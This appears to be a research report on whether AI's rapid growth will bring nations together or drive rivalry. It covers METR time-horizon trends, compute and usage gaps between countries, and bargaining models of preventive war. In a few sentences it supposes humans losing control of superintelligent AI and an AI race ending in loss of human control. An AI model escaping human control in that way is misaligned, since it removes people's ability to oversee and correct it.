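# Whether the Growth of AI Could Bring Nations Together Rather Than Arm Them Against Each Other

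## What is growing, and what a more united world would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, translating or reading medical scans. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, make today's most capable systems, known as frontier models. Training and running these models takes a lot of computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. On several measures, the abilities of frontier models have grown exponentially, meaning they have multiplied by a roughly constant factor over each equal period, as savings do at compound interest.

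Governments disagree about what the rapid growth of AI will lead to. A model that helps a chemist or a programmer can also help an army or a thief, and the growth could tie countries together through shared gains or lead them to arm against each other. To judge which is more likely, we need to define what is growing and what would count as nations coming together.

### The time horizon and its doubling

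People who speak of exponential progress in AI usually have in mind a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure used in the chart. The measure expresses a model's ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

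METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The model then attempts each task six times independently. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks toward zero on long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% in a stricter version.

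A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; a model is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

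If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days, so a modest change in *d* makes a large difference over a year. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a doubling time for that update from the news site The Information. The last column below is calculated from the doubling times.

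| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 3.6 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 130.8 days | about 7 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 17 times |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal relays it | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

The much-quoted doubling time of 89 days is therefore the fastest of several estimates. METR gave it without a confidence interval, and part of the speed came from the new tasks, since the old set yielded 109 days for the same period. Later estimates cluster near four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives that figure for the chart as it stood before November. Four months is a reasonable working estimate, and it still implies an eightfold rise in a year.

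Estimates of long horizons are much less certain than those of short ones. The January set held only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them; the other times were estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the test were too hard for the model. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable.

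The November update adds much longer tasks. According to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra expected about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with her 80th percentile at around 40 hours. So the growth has not visibly slowed, though most human times in the new set are again estimates, and the results can't be compared exactly with older ones because the tasks have changed.

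### From test scores to output and arms

A longer time horizon on METR's tasks does not directly translate into a larger economy or a stronger army. METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. It measures task length by how long the work takes people new to the project, such as new hires, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can also score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check.

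The November results support that last point. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Even so, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, according to Faisal, whereas every model had fallen clearly below it a year earlier.

Data from inside the companies show the same trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) completed real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also differed by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

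In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam draws a harsher conclusion. He argues that AI can handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, while estimates built on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. His comparison is imperfect, because the 16-minute figure includes his own correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and the longer estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability rather than measured directly. METR had also expected a gap, of up to tenfold by Naam's account. Even with generous allowance for all this, AI's performance on real work appears to lag well behind its test results, and a reader who judges a country's strength directly from the chart will overestimate it.

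One reason growth might speed up is that AI now helps to build AI, which METR examined in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

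The steps outside the laboratory are slower. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. If a model designs a better missile guidance system in an afternoon, the defence ministry still has to pay for it, test it, build it and train crews to use it, and none of that work doubles in speed every four months. Cyberattack is the most likely exception because it needs no factory, so a capability shown in a test may soon become a weapon.

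### Three tests of a more united world

"United" could mean anything from a world government to polite diplomacy, and a definition is useful only if the world could fail to meet it. In this report, a more united world is one with less conflict between states, widely shared benefits from AI, and a real say for many states in decisions about AI. Being invited to a conference is not enough to give a state a real say, because it must be able to change the decision.

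The three need not go together. A dominant power could have AI so far ahead that no other state dares to start a war. If it kept the peace for thirty years but let nobody else use its best medical and scientific models, there would be less conflict, but the benefits would hardly have spread.

A company could offer every country free AI tutors and doctors, and schools in a hundred countries could come to depend on the tutors. If the company and its home government alone decided what the tutors could teach and which countries kept the service, the other countries would share in the benefits but have no say in those decisions.

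Or suppose that 150 states set up an assembly on AI, with one vote each and binding rules. Two of its members then go to war over a river, each with AI-guided drones that the rules permit. Having a real say in the assembly did not keep them from fighting.

A policy can therefore do well on one test and badly on another, and its supporters will tend to cite the test it passes. For example, free access for poor countries is good evidence about benefits but little evidence about peace or who decides.

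### Domination, destruction and dual use

The opposite of a united world also takes more than one form. Strong states may use AI to coerce their neighbours, break their defences or take sole control of the technology. Weak states and small groups may use it to do damage that was once beyond them, such as by making a biological weapon without the team of specialists this used to require. Both dangers come from the same growth, because AI is a dual-use technology, with peaceful uses as well as military or criminal ones. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software so that the hospital can repair it can also find that flaw for an attacker. METR's task set includes cybersecurity, so the line on its chart tracks some skills used in both attack and defence.

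Restricting AI to a few states leaves small groups with less to misuse, but gives those states more power over everyone else. Letting it spread widely has the opposite effects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates a US government project to control AI worldwide as low in risk of misuse by rogue actors, but high in risk of war and of a lasting bad regime. It rates a world of lightly regulated companies, much like the present one, as high in risk of misuse and medium in the other two risks. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and have a strong view of their own. Their ratings are judgements, but the direction of the trade-off is hard to dispute.

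They add a danger that belongs to neither form, that humans lose control of the AI itself. It concerns above all superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for AI in general.)

The trade-off is not hopeless, because sharing AI has at least two parts. Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to give other countries access to AI's economic and social gains, such as cheaper diagnosis, better harvest forecasts, or use of a model over the internet. Power sharing means giving them control over the most capable AI, or over decisions about it. A clinic in Malawi that sends scans to a model in Virginia has a benefit, but whoever runs the model can cut off access at any time. If Malawi held a copy of the model, or a vote on the terms of its use, it would have some power. The two are not entirely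 separate, since a country that grows rich from AI can buy power later. Still, a state can share the gains generously while guarding the most dangerous abilities, although this doesn't give other countries any more say over AI.

### Four positions

Those who see AI as a common good want its gains to reach everyone through cooperation. China is the chief advocate of this position among governments. It described AI as an international public good in its 2025 plan for global AI governance and proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Rendall and colleagues, supporters of this position hope that growth will ease tensions and that scarcity will fade as a cause of conflict.

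Others see AI as a race to be won, because whoever leads in it may lead in everything else. US President Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to win the race.

A third camp, which includes Rendall and colleagues, argues that AI is too dangerous to race for because a race could leave humans in control of nothing. Barnett and Scher want the world to build the means to halt frontier development. People with such views have become more worried. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of mass deaths or an overthrown government within six months. But most people, even in his own circle, expect such extreme risks to be years away.

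Others see AI as an ordinary technology that spreads slowly, as electricity did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this position "AI as normal technology" in a 2025 essay. The commentator Richard Hanania shares it, and writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that its holders prefer market indicators to the word of people in the industry.

The four disagree about values and about the factual question of how quickly gains on tests turn into wealth and military power. If OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work are the better guide, governments have more time than the race and danger camps suppose, but they may have less if AI is already speeding up its own development.

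Under either assumption, anyone who wants to steer the growth toward a more united world faces the same steps in the same order. The first is to measure how widely AI has spread and whether the gap between nations is growing. The second is to judge when a shift in power makes war more likely, and what strong and weak states could destroy. The third is to choose what to share, on terms that neither spread weapons nor let the giver pressure the recipient. The fourth is to agree with rivals on limits that each side can check. Choosing an institution and its members comes last, because its design depends on what it has to share and check.

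## Measuring how widely AI is spread and whether the gap between nations grows

How widely AI has spread depends on what is measured. Suppose a nurse in Nairobi asks a chatbot about a drug dose. A company in San Francisco trained the model and collects the subscription fee, and the model runs in Virginia on chips made in Taiwan. In this example, Kenya uses AI but does not own the hardware, earn the income or control the model.

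It helps to distinguish five layers of AI: chips and data centres, frontier models, use, income, and a say in decisions. A country can be strong in one and absent from the rest.

Nobody tracks all five layers in one place. The best figures on chips are in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection in which the research institute Epoch AI uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips end up. For models, the anonymous website *US vs China* relays a comparison from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Microsoft estimates how many people use generative AI, meaning tools that produce text, images or code. The Spanish news agency EFE reports Microsoft's results for April to June 2026 in *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), as does the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告* (2026). Income is the hardest layer to measure, so the revenue of AI companies has to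 be used instead.

| Layer | Indicator | Newest figures | Trend | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Share of AI compute since 2022, from Epoch AI | US 72%, China about 10% | No clear spread to other countries | Location does not reveal who uses the chips |
| Frontier models | Score gap between the best US and Chinese models, from *US vs China* | US ahead by 2.7 percentage points | Down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023 | Rests on people's votes between chatbot answers |
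| Use | Share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI, from EFE and IT之家 | United Arab Emirates 73.3%, Singapore 64.3%, US 33.0% | Gap between rich and poor countries wider in points, almost flat as a ratio | One question counts as much as a day's work |
| Income | Revenue of leading AI firms, from Epoch AI | Six Chinese firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together | No comparable earlier figure | Leaves out what users gain |
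| Say in decisions | None in general use | None | None | A seat in a forum is easy to count and may carry no influence |

### Chips and models

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each holder's share and add up the squares, so that the index is 1 if one country holds everything and 1/*n* if *n* countries hold equal parts. For AI compute, the United States and China alone give

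0.72² + 0.10² ≈ 0.53.

The other 18% adds less than 0.02 if no other country holds more than China. The index is therefore between 0.53 and 0.55, slightly above the 0.50 it would be if two countries split all the chips evenly. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 0.18 as highly concentrated. The United States has about 30 times as much AI compute per person as China.

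China's share is the least certain of these figures. Staff of the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese computing as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems in a country that discloses little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion.

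Still, this uncertainty has a limited effect on China's estimated share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would be about a third of China's total, which puts that total at about two million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 17.1 million chips worldwide, so China would hold about 12%. Even at the top of the smuggling range, its share would be only about 17%.

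It is hard to tell whether compute is becoming more or less concentrated by country. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the performance of known chip clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that older computing powers such as Britain, Germany and Japan had by then fallen to marginal roles. The newer figures put China's share at 10%, but they are based on trade and production rather than known clusters, so the drop does not mean that China lost ground.

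Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe 5% and all other countries outside the US 11%. That would leave the United States with almost 70%, close to its current share. The figure for China may be too high. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

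A country whose share of the world's computing power stays constant still gains a lot of computing power. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that keeps 1% of the total has about eleven times as much after two years. That is enough to run services it could not have run before, though it is no closer to the leader.

Ownership, unlike location, has plainly become more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. But the owners are often not the users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers rent the chips they train on. Much of the world can rent them too, and if a hospital in Jakarta does so, its work appears in the figures as American compute.

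The gap in models looks much smaller. On a popular leaderboard where people vote between pairs of chatbot answers, the best Chinese model trails the best American one by only 2.7 points, although China has about a seventh as much compute. Chinese developers may be more efficient, and they can learn from published research and from the behaviour of American models. Ordinary users also probably can no longer tell strong models apart in a short chat. Their votes are a poor measure of performance on the week-long tasks where the newest models now differ, so the 2.7-point difference probably understates the gap.

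Poleg, who writes the site *Old/New*, adds up the estimated training compute of frontier models in one of Epoch AI's databases and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Such counts depend on how one assigns models to countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) assigns each model to the country where its main organisation is located, while Poleg divides a multinational model equally among the countries involved. A laboratory in London with an American owner can count as British, American or half of each, but none of these choices would add Africa or South America to the count.

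### Use, income and a say

AI use has spread much further than AI production. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and its other reports divide the world into a Global North of mostly rich countries and a Global South of mostly poorer ones. Microsoft measures use from anonymous data on what people do on their devices, and adjusts for its market share, internet access and population. The first two rows below come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and the last from EFE. The gaps and ratios are calculated from these figures.

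| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and its *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South. That is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but relative to where each began, both grew by about 8% in that half-year. In the latest quarter the South grew slightly faster, by 5.2% against 4.7%. The gap is growing in percentage points, but the South is not falling behind in proportion.

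A third way to describe the gap is in years. If the South keeps adding 0.8 points a quarter, as it did in the spring of 2026, it will reach 22.9% in the second half of 2028, about three years after the North was at that level. That is a short lag by historical standards, since many poor countries got electricity and telephones decades after the rich ones.

Use also varies within the North. The United States, which makes most of the leading models, ranks only 21st. The rate is 49.4% in Norway and 30.6% in neighbouring Finland, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. Among middle-income countries, Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* gives 25.9% for Colombia, 21.4% for Mexico and 20.2% for Brazil. A government can evidently do a good deal to raise use without owning a frontier model.

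ETN also reports the measure's most serious omission, which is that Microsoft does not yet cover all the newer AI services. Microsoft expects its next edition to raise China's rate in particular. If these figures include China in the South, as such groupings usually do, part of the measured divide will disappear when coverage improves.

User counts also don't show how much each person uses AI. Anthropic publishes an index that divides each country's share of the use of its Claude models by its share of the world's working-age population, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, Indonesia at 0.36, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. Claude use per working-age person was therefore about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India, and 23 times as high as in Nigeria.

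Those ratios are far above the 1.78 in Microsoft's table, partly because they compare single countries near the extremes. Claude is also only one product, many of its users write software for a living, and Anthropic does not offer it in China. People who hide their location with a VPN can also inflate the numbers for small countries. But the difference in intensity is probably real, and it matters for output. A student who asks for homework help once a month and a firm that runs agents all night each count as one user.

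Income explains much of the pattern. Anthropic found that, across countries, a 1% higher GDP per head went with a 0.7% higher index. At that rate, a country ten times as rich uses Claude about five times as much per head (10^0.7 ≈ 5), so use is less unequal than income. Use is also much less concentrated than compute. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) reports that the United States accounts for 21.6% of Claude's use and India for 7.2%, followed by Brazil, Japan and South Korea with 3.7% each. These shares give a concentration index between 0.06 and 0.08, compared with at least 0.53 for compute.

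The intensity gap shows no sign of closing yet. In January 2026, Anthropic described use across countries as "persistently uneven", whereas American states were converging fast enough to reach equal use in two to five years. By February, Anthropic ranked Canada above Australia, whose index was 4.1, so Canada's must have risen well above the 2.9 in the September report. Canada is only one country, and the samples may differ, but the increase came where use was already high.

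People in richer and poorer countries also use AI differently. Blu Radio, citing Microsoft's analysis of its Copilot assistant, reports that homework questions are 32.3% more common in emerging economies than the world average, and learning new skills on one's own is 29.2% more common. Users in the Global North lean toward advice, search and shopping. If AI teaches well, users in the South may be getting more lasting value from each hour of use, though nobody has measured this.

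The evidence on income is thin. Revenue is easy to trace by country, and Epoch AI estimates that nearly all of it goes to American firms, but it doesn't measure the gains to users. If a Kenyan workshop pays an American firm $100 a month for a service that saves it $300, Kenya is $200 better off, but the revenue figures include only the $100. Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026) reports a World Bank finding that formal businesses in Nigeria have reached levels of AI adoption comparable to those in the United States. This contrasts sharply with Nigeria's 0.2 on Anthropic's index, but much of the Nigerian workforce is outside formal business. It is too early to isolate AI's effect in the national accounts of any poor country.

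No index measures how much say each country has in decisions about AI. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect the sharing of AI's benefits to follow the pattern in medicine and space, where poorer countries gave up samples or signed treaties and gained little control. They see more promise in market size. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, and a company that needs Indian customers has to listen to the Indian government. Using AI can therefore give a country influence, but only if it has enough users to give it bargaining power.

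### Forces that narrow the gap

The price of any given AI ability falls quickly. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, which a computer must hold in memory to run it). A university or ministry can afford the hardware for the smaller model but not for the larger one. The savings apply to abilities that the most advanced models have had for a while, but the newest abilities remain expensive.

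Many of the cheap models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes their parameters. Anyone with enough compute can run and alter such a model, and nobody can recall it. By common estimates, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Microsoft noted in its account of 2025 that free and open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek have spread in Africa and other places that American firms serve poorly.

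A four-month lag between models does not imply a four-month lag between countries, because a country also needs chips and electricity to run an open model for millions of people. Estimates of the lag between models rest on test scores, which developers can train for, and leave out models that companies have not released. Even so, the lag limits how long a company can charge a high price for the same ability.

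Better performance in local languages also helps AI spread. Microsoft partly credits improvements in Asian languages for the fast growth in AI use in South Korea, Thailand and Japan early in 2026. Use in South Korea then rose another 3.5 points in a single quarter, to 40.6%. African languages have had less attention. LINGUA Africa, which Microsoft, Google.org and the Gates Foundation support, has $5.5 million. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year by Epoch AI's count, so a very small share of it could do much to improve AI in African languages.

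The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a more general reason to think that countries without frontier models can do well. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that industrial revolutions change which country is strongest because general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, electricity or computers, give the advantage to the country that spreads them through its whole economy. The usual explanation credits the country that invents the key product, dominates the new industry and collects the profits. Spreading a technology through an economy takes decades and depends more on a wide base of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant ones.

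His main cases fit this well. Germany led in chemicals, the prestigious science-based industry of the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and used new machinery in one industry after another. Japan took the lead in several electronics industries in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It fell short because it was slower to adopt computers in the rest of its economy.

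If Ding is right, figures on use are a better guide to the future than figures on compute, and Singapore may gain more from its 64.3% rate of use than it would from a model of its own. But his theory is about great powers and gives poor countries no reason to expect the same gains, since what they lack most is the base of engineers that diffusion requires. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. If so, diffusion would widen the American lead over China.

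The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that developing countries do not need to build the largest models but must adapt imported tools to their own languages and institutions. The bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) suggests that these countries could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. Those gaps are very large, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics for using AI at all.

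### Forces that widen it

Frontier models keep getting more expensive to make, even as older capabilities get cheaper. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to *US vs China*. Those figures exclude state funding, which plays a larger role in China. Countries such as Kenya and Peru are not competing at this level. The few companies that can afford to build frontier models are also pulling ahead. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole and may take a much larger share of it within a few years.

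The profits go to the owners. This need not make anyone else poorer, as the Kenyan workshop suggests, but it can where AI replaces something that a poor country sells. Suppose an American insurer pays a call centre in Manila $1 million a year, then switches to an AI service for $300,000. The insurer saves $700,000, the AI company earns $300,000, and the Philippines loses the whole million. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument in a 2021 paper on AI and development. Cheap labour is what many poor countries have to sell, and selling it is how South Korea and China grew rich, but labour-saving technology lowers its price.

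Korinek and Stiglitz add that a poor country cannot easily tax the winners, because they are abroad. Within the United States, a government could in principle tax an AI company and support the workers it displaced, but no government has that power over both San Francisco and Manila. Korinek and Stiglitz describe mechanisms and do not forecast the size of the effect. Their argument applies most strongly to countries that live by exporting services, and less to those where most people farm.

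AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap fastest. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this speed-up has begun, though outsiders cannot check how much of it is due to AI. If better models help build still better ones, the country that has them first will be ahead and will also improve faster. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that without an agreement to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely".

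The World Bank uses almost the same phrase about developing countries. If both are right, poor countries and the leaders would each gain a century of progress, and the poor countries would end the decade far better off but still about as many years behind. The improvement is what matters to a family that gets clean water and a doctor, but a defence ministry may care more about the remaining gap.

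### What a lead is worth

If a follower can do today what the leader could do *L* months ago, and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). With a lead of four months and a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lead gives a factor of 4. METR's January estimates of the doubling time range from 89 to 197 days, so a four-month lead would give a factor between about 1.5 and 2.6.

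This result assumes that the lag stays fixed in months. That is reasonable if followers catch up by reading papers, hiring staff and studying released models, because these take about the same time however fast the leader moves. But if followers also use AI in their own research and always stay at half the leader's level, the factor stays at 2, and faster growth shortens the lag from four months to two. There is not enough evidence to choose between these assumptions, and both could be too optimistic about the followers if the leader stopped releasing its best models. The factor also applies only to the quantity that doubles. If that is METR's time horizon, a factor of 4 means that the leader's AI can complete tasks four times as long, not that the leader has four times the output or military strength.

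Growth in output is a separate calculation. Take a country with 25% of world output, roughly the American share at market exchange rates, and suppose that AI makes it grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's begins at 1 to 3 and rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03 each year:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (1/3) × (1.30/1.03)^*t*,

where *s* is its share after *t* years. It has half of world output after 4.7 years and 90% after 14.2. The rest of the world is by then about 50% richer than at the start. Nobody has taken anything from it, yet its share has fallen from 75% to 10%.

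Forethought, a research group for which MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper, has argued that one country could outgrow all others combined without conquering anyone. The argument depends on growth rates rising over time. If every country grows at the same steady rate, one that starts a few years late stays behind by a constant proportion. But if growth keeps speeding up, the leader is always growing faster, so the same delay leaves the late starter proportionally further behind each year.

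Those who see AI as a normal technology would not accept the figure of 30% annual growth. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of adoption depends on how fast people, firms and laws can change, and that this pace has not increased much. Factories took decades to gain from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. No large economy has grown by 30% a year for a decade; China managed about 10% at its best. On this view, no country gets far ahead of the others, and the gap between them depends on familiar things such as schools and power lines.

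The historical record supports them on speed but is less reassuring about equality. Anthropic points out that electrification and the combustion engine, which spread slowly, also brought a great divergence in living standards between countries. *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the bank compares AI with steam power and the internet, and warns that countries that fail to act could see inequality and market power grow. If AI is a normal technology, it is unlikely to take over the world economy suddenly, but it could still leave a poor country just as far behind in 2060.

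Changing one assumption at a time gives very different futures:

| Growth of the leading country | Growth of the rest | Half of world output | 90% of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 4.7 years | 14.2 years |
| 30% | 15% | 9.0 years | 26.9 years |
| 10% | 3% | 16.7 years | 50.1 years |
| 30% | 3% for five years, then 30% | 4.7 years | never |

In the last row, the country's share levels off at 52%, so how long the others take to follow matters more than how fast the leader grows. With a delay of three years, about as long as the South's lag behind the North in using AI, the share would level off at 40%. With a delay of four months, like that of open-weight models, it would level off below 27%, hardly above where it began.

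The weak point is the assumption that other countries could grow as fast as the leader. If 30% growth requires a proportional supply of chips, countries that together hold 28% of the world's compute could not achieve it, however well trained their engineers were. They would have to rent compute from the leader, on the leader's terms. But if they can get the compute, reducing the years their firms, schools and hospitals take to adopt AI would protect their share far more than having the newest model a few months sooner.

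## Judging when a shift in power makes war more likely

A country that expects to fall behind can try to catch up, accept a smaller share, or attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Its choice depends partly on how large the gap will be, but more on how quickly the gap opens and whether it can trust the leading country's promises about what it will do afterwards.

### Why states fight when a bargain would suit both

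War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. The political scientist Fearon (1995) starts from this waste in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Suppose two states claim a province worth 1,000, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each of them 50. War is then worth 450 to each. If they split the province evenly, they get 500 each, because they save the 100 that war would have destroyed. Any division that gives both more than 450 is better for both than fighting, which raises the question of why states ever fail to find one.

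Some leaders are irrational, and others benefit from war while soldiers suffer the harm. Fearon accepts that both matter, but he wanted to know what could stop even rational governments from making a deal to avoid war. He found two convincing causes, private information and the inability to make a binding promise.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how private information can make war more likely. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they saw no need for real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, which meant the two sides' estimates added up to well over 100 percent. Japan's leaders had a more accurate view because their intelligence was much better, but they couldn't convince Russia. Russia had no reason to believe them without proof, and proof would have revealed Japan's war plan.

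AI makes this kind of mistake easier to make. Governments can count planes and missiles by satellite, but AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are often wrong, as Rendall and colleagues point out. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

The other cause is a commitment problem, where a bargain would suit both sides but fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it later. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the usual case. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. Both know nothing will hold the rising state to that promise once it is stronger, so the declining state may start a preventive war, fighting now to avoid a worse position later.

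In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept, even if it has no reason to fear invasion. His example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled much of the Gulf's oil, it could have set terms for a country that depended on that oil. A state that relied on a rival's AI might have a similar worry.

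Scholars disagree about how often such fears cause wars. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. German leaders in July 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Their fear made them more willing to gamble, but it probably would not have caused the war alone.

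Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks that scholars have relied too much on private information to explain war. The more Britain learned about Hitler's aims in the 1930s, the more willing it became to fight. Ignorance also doesn't easily explain long civil wars, because after a few years the fighters know each other well. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. If Powell is right, better intelligence about AI will prevent some wars, but not those that start because one side doesn't trust the other to keep a promise.

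### A worked example

Two states divide a stream of income worth 100 a year. Income next year counts for 0.9 as much as income now (the discount factor), so the whole stream is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. A war settles ownership for good and costs each side 50. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning this year but only a 0.1 chance from next year on, because its rival is about to field far better AI.

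Fighting now is worth this much to the declining state:

0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450.

To keep the peace, the rising state can hand over the full 100 this year. From next year, though, a war would be worth only 0.1 × 1,000 − 50 = 50 to the declining state. In Fearon's model, the rising state then demands all it can get without provoking a fight, which leaves its rival with 50. Peace is therefore worth at most

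100 + 0.9 × 50 = 145,

and the declining state fights.

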